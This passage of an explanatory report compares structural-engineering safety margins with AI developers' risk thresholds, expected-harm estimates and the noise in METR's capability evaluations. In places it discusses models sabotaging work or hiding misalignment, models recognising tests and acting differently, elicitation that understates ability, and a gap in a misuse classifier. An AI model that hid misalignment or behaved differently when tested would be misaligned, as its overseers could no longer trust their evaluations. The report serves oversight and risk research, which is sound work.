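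### Why engineers call these probabilities notional

Like Galambos, the National Bureau of Standards calls these probabilities notional, useful at best for comparing designs. One reason is that the targets lie far out in the tails of the distributions. The table compares three curves for the strength of a material with 15% scatter, all with the same mean and standard deviation. The Weibull curve, which engineers often use for brittle materials, has a longer lower tail than the other two.

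| Assumed curve | Strength that 95% of specimens exceed, as a share of the mean | Chance that strength is below half the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.77 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Normal | 0.75 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Weibull | 0.73 | 1 in 390 |

Testing a few dozen specimens would hardly distinguish these curves, yet the probabilities in the last column differ by a factor of about a thousand. The American group faced this problem with glued timber and calculated with both distributions, because the evidence conflicted on whether the timber's strength followed a lognormal or a Weibull distribution.

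The probabilities also leave out human error, and JCSS's targets are for structures as designed, not as built.

Codes often miss their stated targets. In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, a study for the European Commission, Markova, Sousa and colleagues calculated the reliability index β for members designed with the Eurocode parameters chosen by 20 European countries. At a typical mix of loads, β ranged from 2.9 for a composite floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. Read literally, these values correspond to failure probabilities of 1 in 540 and 1 in 190 billion. Members in the most common kinds of building matched the recommended level. Those that fell short included steel, timber and composite members in buildings for crowds, such as concert halls. Markova and colleagues note that a whole structure is normally more reliable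 than any one member, and they judge the overall level of reliability to be good.

*Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* confirms that the size of such shortfalls depends strongly on the statistical models. Köhler and colleagues consider the spread they found between designs more robust than the average.

A more accurate design formula can sometimes make up a safety shortfall without more material. Slobbe (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, found that the European factor for concrete in shear was about 20% below its optimal value. Another formula predicted the test results more accurately, so it needed a smaller margin and allowed about 13% more design strength at the same safety target. A more accurate AI test could, in principle, justify a looser operating limit in the same way.

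### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit that a developer could adopt. A risk threshold limits the probability or expected amount of harm. For example, a company might decide that releasing a model must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, that triggers required safeguards or a halt. In these terms, a building code's target reliability is a risk threshold. A capability threshold is more like the rated load of a lift. People can check directly whether a lift is within its rated load, but the limit protects them only if someone has worked out how load relates to risk.

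Risk thresholds expressed in deaths or dollars let a developer hold biology and cyberattacks to the same standard. Capability thresholds chosen separately for each field may allow far more risk in one than in the other. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk a new model poses is acceptable.

Estimating the risk is the hard part, because there are few past AI incidents to learn from. The necessary information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them. And a company that must stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. When developers decide whether to release a model, they should consider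 risk estimates but rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Structural engineering divides the work in a similar way. Code writers deal with the probabilities, and designers only check a factored load against a factored strength. But code writers have tested formulas that connect the probabilities to the designers' check, and AI developers don't yet have an equivalent.

A risk threshold also needs to specify the period it covers and which risk it counts. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. They generally prefer to count only the risk that a model adds to an existing danger, which requires a baseline for comparison. If every developer assumes that its competitors will release dangerous models anyway, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

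California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to address catastrophic risks from AI, and both define how severe the harm must be to count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) summarises that level in both laws as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law sets a maximum probability for such an event, whereas building codes limit the probability of collapse through a target reliability index, β.

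### An expected-harm calculation

Anterola and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, tried to fill in the missing quantities for cybercrime. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average loss from a success. They add up the results for ten types of attack, from simple phishing to national-scale sabotage. The example is a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, on the assumption that anyone could use it through a public service. Four of the ten types show how the total comes about.

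| Type of attack | Added attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Added loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 0.12 | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 0.20 | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 0.60 | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.002 | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |
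| All ten types | | | | $67.9 billion |

They then multiply by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, almost zero for use only inside the company, and 2 for open weights, which let anyone download the model and remove its safeguards. Exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, and to about 0.7% to meet a limit of $500 million.

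Few of the inputs come from evidence. The model completed six of ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which gives the 0.60 for ransomware. An outside estimate puts annual global losses from cybercrime at $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That interval alone moves the allowable exposure for the $1 billion limit from about 7% to 0.7%. The split between types of attack, the number of added attempts, most of the success rates and all the exposure factors are guesses. Anterola and colleagues say so and call them illustrative priors.

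Their total depends heavily on those guesses. The risk indicator hardly affects it, because most of the total comes from low-skill crime that the test doesn't measure. By their figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in losses. The calculation also applies the higher success rate only to the added attempts. If existing criminals improved as much in the six less sophisticated types of attack, the same figures would add another $96.5 billion. Anterola and colleagues calculate that defensive uses of AI could reduce the total to $30.7 billion if they prevented three-quarters of the added losses from the simplest crimes.

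Their firmest conclusion is that harm from public access exceeds the limit of $1 billion a year across the whole range of estimates for total cybercrime. That limit is demanding, because it is only 0.2% of the central estimate. For access restricted to vetted users, they calculate $0.32 billion, which is under the limit, but harm would exceed it if exposure were a little over three times what they guessed. Engineers can use notional probabilities to compare designs because the comparison uses data on loads and strengths. Here, the comparison between ways of releasing the model mostly reflects the guessed exposure factors.

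An annual expected loss also differs from the legal trigger, since SB 53 counts the damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use $1 billion only as an order of magnitude. The difference can be large in either direction. In their calculation, phishing adds nearly two million successful frauds of $10,000 each, none of them close to a catastrophe. Conversely, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, the kind of event the laws are about, adds only $100 million to the expected annual loss, a tenth of the limit.

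The same inputs can give a figure closer to the legal definition. Only two of the ten attack types cost more than $1 billion per success on average. Together they add 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or an annual chance of about 1 in 380. Engineers state targets in this form, but the number depends entirely on guesses about how many more attempts AI would prompt and how many of them would succeed.

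Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget, because no model before 2026 had done so. This trigger doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a numerical limit.

### A target without a track record

In his history for NIST, Bruce Ellingwood, who led the 1980 American study, lists three ways to set a safety target. Code writers can assess designs that have proved acceptable, rely on professional consensus, or follow a decision by legislators or regulators. The first isn't yet possible for AI. Suppose that 50 advanced models had each been in public use for three years without a catastrophe. Those 150 model-years would show, with 95% confidence, only that the next model's annual probability of catastrophe was below about 2%,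 and only if that model resembled the earlier ones. The European target for an ordinary building is an annual failure probability of about 1.3 in a million.

The record of buildings can't confirm a figure like that either, but code writers who match existing practice don't need it to. They calculate β for the old and new designs with the same distributions and data. If the assumed tail is wrong, it is wrong for both, and much of the error cancels. The judgement that buildings of about this strength are acceptable carries over from the old code to the new one. Without accepted practice to match, an AI developer would have to trust the calculated probability itself, which structural engineers advise against even for steel beams.

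People usually reply that the target for AI could come from other hazards. Most regulators appear to have set their limits this way, according to Koessler and colleagues, and many use a limit of one in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. British nuclear regulators treat a risk to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Maritime regulators took their ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, which had good statistics and an excellent safety record. Limits like these reflect what people tolerate in general, so regulators can apply them to a new technology that has no history of its own.

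Limits on acceptable risk differ widely between industries and countries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. A limit for AI would therefore depend largely on which of these it was based on. The units differ too, since aviation measures risk per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per plant-year. A limit of 1 in a million for each AI model would allow a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 if a hundred models were in use. American regulators of rocket launches dealt with a similar problem by replacing separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit on the total risk from all three.

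Borrowing a safety target also assumes that the hazards are similar, and AI's worst outcomes may be far larger than a building collapse or a plane crash. If a building whose collapse would kill ten people is allowed a failure probability of 1.3 in a million a year, an event that would kill a million people needs a probability of about 1 in 80 billion a year to have the same expected number of deaths. No test programme could demonstrate a probability that low. Structural codes reach their limit at much smaller losses. JCSS's targets cover buildings for which construction and failure together cost up to ten times as much as construction alone. Above that ratio, if the absolute cost of failure is also large, JCSS calls for a full cost-benefit analysis and warns that the conclusion might be not to build at all.

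JCSS's targets are also hard to apply to irreversible harm, because JCSS set them on the assumption that owners repair or rebuild after a failure. A city can replace a collapsed bridge and learn from the wreckage, and Ellingwood writes that structural engineering has progressed largely by learning from its mistakes. Neither replacement nor learning is possible after an irreversible harm.

AI's benefits may be exceptional too, and Koessler and colleagues point out that greater benefits can justify a less strict limit. They suggest that AI may therefore need its own cost-benefit analysis, although company revenue would be a poor measure of benefits such as scientific advances. The analysis would have to compare benefits and harms that are both very large and very uncertain, and small changes in either estimate could reverse the result.

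Risk limits borrowed from other fields are more useful as a ceiling than as a target. Britain treats a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable, even for the transport of dangerous substances. That is among the looser limits that Koessler and colleagues cite, so a developer would find it hard to defend exceeding it. How far below the ceiling to go is a political decision, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make it. Until regulators set an acceptable probability for the harms that the new laws describe, each developer chooses its own limit.

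## What limits do AI developers use now, and how were they chosen?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches one. Nearly all the limits in these frameworks are capability thresholds written in words, and staff judge from test scores and other evidence whether a model fits the description. A few contain numbers, but the companies have not shown how they derived those numbers.

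### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy covers four dangers.

| Danger | Threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use them |
| New chemical or biological weapons | The model can stand in for one of the few world-leading experts that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
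| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on the model so heavily, and it has such access and ability, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation |

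Footnotes and brackets make some of the wording more precise. For example, "few" experts means hundreds, and "competitive cost" means within a factor of five. But Anthropic ties none of the four thresholds to a test score, and says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one.

Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. In its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Since version 3.0, of February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It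 recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that users, thieves, malicious employees and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

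Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a model that meets the automated research threshold. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show that their catastrophic risks are contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions. If they justify a decision largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve it.

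In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, GovAI welcomes the candour of this approach because it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two levels, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented ones. For example, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI screens models with automated tests, supplemented by closer expert study. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, then makes a recommendation to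 the company's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says these safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, objects that OpenAI gives no level of assurance for the safeguards and so commits to little. A designer told only to make a beam sufficiently strong would likewise not know what level of safety to meet.

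According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said under its earlier, simpler limit that it would not release any model that posed more than a medium risk. After the revision, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach.

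Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the third version of its framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is closer to a risk threshold than the other companies' wording because it mentions expected harm, but the framework gives no probability for that harm. Early warning tests have alert thresholds below the critical level. If a model reaches the critical level, a company governance body must accept a written safety case before general release.

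All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so it is the easiest one to compare.

| Company | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier rate of AI progress, observed or expected, or a model that could replace all the research staff |
| OpenAI, Critical level | A generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or a superhuman research agent |
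| Google DeepMind, highest level | A model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost |

Anthropic's limit is a factor of two and OpenAI's is a factor of five. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also has a High level that takes effect earlier, when a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Still, the two companies measure much the same thing, and neither has published a calculation that connects its number to a chance of harm. A structural code committee could at least explain why snow needs a larger factor than dead load by citing how much each load varies.

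### A limit of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's threshold of a doubled rate of progress had its first serious test in 2026. At a doubled rate, one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. Anthropic illustrates this with effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at a doubled rate.

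In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined the unredacted report and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

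Nobody measures the pace of research precisely enough to tell from an estimate 1.5% below a limit that the true value is also below it. The threshold has no stated allowance for error. Applying the threshold also requires a judgement about causes, because the doubling must be plausibly attributable in large part to automation, not to extra staff or computing power.

Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Forecasts make sense for an early warning because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the progress shows up on a benchmark.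 Anthropic had acknowledged a week earlier that it had in the past recognised an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing them.

The response was also largely discretionary. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The policy does not make such a pause automatic at this threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, presents the company's recent actions as first steps towards legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. He still considers a halt to development itself infeasible and undesirable.

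### What became of the early safety buffers

The first versions of the frameworks came closer to engineering practice because they had schedules for repeating the tests and, in one case, a numerical margin.

| First framework | Repeat the tests when effective compute has grown by | Or after | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 6 times |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough | No number |
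| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate", no number |

Anthropic intended its tests to trigger an alarm while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If a model just avoided the alarm, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next round of tests, leaving it a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, below that level. This sixfold buffer therefore mainly covered growth between tests. Only the remaining factor of 1.5 was available for everything else that could go wrong, such as tests that understated what the model could do.

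In an October 2024 review kept on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, including letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially understated those abilities was low, but it didn't express the shortfall in effective compute, so nobody could compare it with the 1.5.

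A buffer measured in compute also gives less time when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, the last factor of 1.5 takes about two months. At the doubled rate, it takes about one, which leaves people half as long to prepare safeguards when the danger is growing fastest.

Google DeepMind's schedule needed an even larger buffer. With a sixfold interval between tests, a sixfold buffer would be used up by the next test, leaving no allowance for error.

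Anthropic's choice of six is harder to explain. The buffer had to exceed four because of the interval between tests, but the company published no data that favoured six over five or ten. It dropped the number in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in the current policy, the science of evaluation was not mature enough for confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. The 2024 review also found that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had used observation and rough predictions instead, and considered the risk of doing so minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly.

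At the same time, Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind replaced their numerical schedules with more general rules. Limits on training, based on measures such as training loss, have a different weakness that appears when training conditions change.

Anthropic replaced its sixfold buffer with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold, whereas a structural committee that lacked data on a load would usually keep a cautious factor until better data arrived. Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because a buffer that nobody can measure gives false comfort. But outsiders can't easily see whether Anthropic has changed its idea of "far enough", as they could with a factor of six.

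### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

Safety margins returned in July 2025 with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Its safety chapter requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

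The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for several sources of uncertainty. A model's abilities may improve after the assessment. The assessment itself may be wrong, since testers may not have brought out the model's full abilities and similar assessments have been inaccurate before. People may also find ways around the safeguards or switch them off.

This is the closest any AI rule comes to partial factors, because it lists the uncertainties separately. The reference to past accuracy is especially close to model uncertainty, which engineers estimate from tests on real beams. An AI developer could build a similar record by writing down what it expects each AI model to be able to do and comparing this with what users later discover.

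However, the Code doesn't require such a record. It also doesn't specify a size for the margin, a method of calculating one, or a target reliability, so two signatories could adopt very different margins and both call them appropriate. Its drafters may have had little choice, since Anthropic had abandoned its own number the year before for lack of evidence.

OpenAI explains how it complies with the Code and California's law in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework. The document adds sections on harmful manipulation, loss of control, and who in the company is responsible for managing risk. Anthropic likewise uses separate compliance documents to address legal definitions of catastrophic risk. No signatory is on record as deriving a numerical margin from data on the uncertainties the Code lists.

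### Why developers rely on judgement

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of the companies' policies. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or descriptive.

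The assessors wanted companies to pair their limits, so that when an indicator of danger reaches a stated level, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach a matching level. They also wanted risk modelling to show why each pairing keeps the remaining risk tolerable. Structural engineers compare load with resistance in the same way. A company that adopted the best practices among the twelve companies would have scored 54% overall but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, so companies have few good examples to copy in this area. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not what they do, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026.

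In an April 2026 review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the first step of risk management, defining what a system is for. Most existing AI standards date from when each system had a narrow purpose. The dangers of a general-purpose model depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what they build with it. Most organisations don't systematically list the possible misuses. Unlike the writers of a building code, a developer that can't define the class of uses has no set of typical cases over which to calibrate its limits.

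Developers also have practical reasons to avoid fixed tests. Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or trigger well before the real danger begins, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. Also, once models score near the maximum on a test, it can't distinguish a model just short of a threshold from one far beyond it. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated in this way by August 2026, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

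Even the thresholds have been hard to keep fixed. Anthropic revised the one for automated research in April and July 2026, and the one for new biological weapons in May. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other causes slow it down enough that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic also conceded that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice. Legal exposure may also make companies more cautious about precise wording, since vague promises are harder to violate and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

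These are good reasons for using judgement, but they don't show that the judgement is accurate. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

In one such judgement, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process itself and tests of the finished models. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on whether they can fail together. Suppose, for illustration,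 that each would miss a misaligned model one time in five. All four would miss it one time in 625 if the failures were independent, but one time in five if they all shared the same weakness. One such weakness that Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR published its review of that part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They give much less credit to the safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In structural terms, they think the structure is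 standing because the load is light, which is little evidence of how it would bear a heavier one. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

No margin of this kind protects against some errors. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic retrospectively raised its estimate of that risk. Structural engineers rely on inspection to catch such mistakes.

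### Comparing the upper end with the limit

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend that developers compare the threshold with the upper end of the uncertainty interval around a risk estimate, rather than with the average. The more uncertain the estimate is, the further below the threshold it has to be. Developers could apply this rule without a full calibration.

Suppose the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, a figure assumed here for illustration. A developer who judges by the average would find the acceleration below the limit of 2, although there is a 44% chance that the true value is above it. The Berkeley rule counts the threshold as crossed, because the upper end of the 95% interval is 2.36, which is 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. The estimate would have to be below about 1.6 to pass. Halving the standard error would raise that cutoff to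 about 1.8, which gives the developer a reason to measure more precisely.

The rule can also be strict where evidence is poor. In the cybercrime calculation by Anterola and colleagues, using the upper end of the range for global losses instead of the central estimate would halve the exposure a developer could allow. A developer might reasonably object that its limit is stricter because of uncertainty about crime in general, which its own tests cannot reduce.

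Unlike the sixfold buffer, this kind of margin has a stated purpose and a size calculated from data, though someone still has to choose the confidence level. With its usual target, the European method for structural loads uses 2.66 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.96, which would lower the highest passing estimate in the example from 1.6 to about 1.5. Structural engineers derive the 2.66 from a target reliability, whereas the 95% level behind the 1.96 is a convention.

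The interval also reflects only the errors the analyst included. METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. If the underlying figures are too low, the whole interval is too low.

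## How noisy are the indicators of AI risk?

To leave a margin for error, a developer needs to know how large the errors in its risk indicators are. The uncertainty intervals that evaluators publish mostly cover sampling error, the error from testing a model on a limited number of tasks. But scores also depend on how much effort the testers put in, and they stop being informative once a model passes nearly every task. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Even a perfect measurement of ability would not establish how much harm that ability could do.

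### Few tasks and few runs

METR's time horizon is a good example of sampling error, because METR publishes its method and its intervals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR fits a curve to each model's results. The chance of success on a task of t hours is

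P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

METR estimates a model's time horizon from over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task six times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about twelve times the lower, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the 2019–2025 pace of slightly less than two doublings a year. The interval is so wide partly because only 19 of the tasks take people longer than eight hours.

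Running the same tasks more often wouldn't reduce the uncertainty much. METR notes that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a model shows the same pattern on 19 tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each mixed task. One run of each task gives an average success rate with a standard error of 11.5 percentage points. Six runs of each task reduce that to 9.7 points, and unlimited runs to 9.4. Doubling the number of tasks, with six runs each, reduces it to 6.9. An analyst who treated six runs of 19 tasks as 114 independent runs would report 4.7 points, about half the correct standard error.

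The human times are uncertain as well. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times, but for some tasks it has only estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with uncertain human times, which widened the intervals by only 14%. Shifting the times for every task in the same direction, by as much as the spread between people, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

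The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow, so an operating limit based on growth would be more robust than one stated in hours. A bias that changes with task length could still distort the growth rate. This could happen if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

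Task length in hours is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A safety buffer set as a multiple of the horizon would cover different amounts of progress at different points on the scale.

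### Scores depend on effort

A model's score depends on how much computing testers let it use, which tools they give it and how they prompt it. For example, Folkerts and colleagues tested models on the simulated 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues used in their harm calculation. They found that performance kept rising as the budget grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Since performance had not levelled off, even the result at 100 million tokens was a lower bound on what the models could do.

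Prompting can matter as much as budget. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, to attack web browsers. Working offline in a sandbox, the model compromised six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome, but they warn that better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. Someone who had tested only Chrome could have concluded that the model was harmless.

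Too little effort always lowers the score, so this error leads to false clearance. METR tries to limit it by adjusting its tools on a small, separate set of tasks before the main test and checking afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. These steps catch obvious failures, but they can't rule out that someone will later find a better method. Testers can also plot the score against the budget and extend the curve, but they then have to choose where to stop, which means guessing how much an attacker would spend.

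### When the tests run out

In May 2026, when METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's horizon was reportedly at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of about 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval is narrower in relative terms than the one for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was closer to the limit of the test. Such an interval reflects how results vary between the tasks METR has, so it can't show how the model would have done on harder ones.

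Those harder tasks matter for safety because an attacker can often try again, so a capability may be dangerous even if the model succeeds only one time in ten. If b is 1 in the formula above, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete a 108-hour task one time in ten, but that prediction is based almost entirely on results from much shorter tasks.

In its next evaluations, METR came to depend more on the company it was evaluating as its own tests ran out. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It added a few tests of its own over ten working days. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial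 step up from an earlier model on tasks with checkable results. Its main evidence was one test, which involves training a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget, and further information from Anthropic.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's fuller account of why these abilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR has added much longer tasks and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete work that takes a person about a week. This time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR can now measure longer horizons, but the scale is less certain because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

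METR also added open-ended tasks that people have to grade. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's research, and the staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use. There are only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

Task length may not measure difficulty well for very long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that a project lasting many months usually breaks into pieces of a few weeks or less, which different people can work on in parallel. A model that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on much larger projects. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project is itself a long task. But to the extent that it works, a limit set at several hundred hours would take effect too late.

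### Models that behave differently under test

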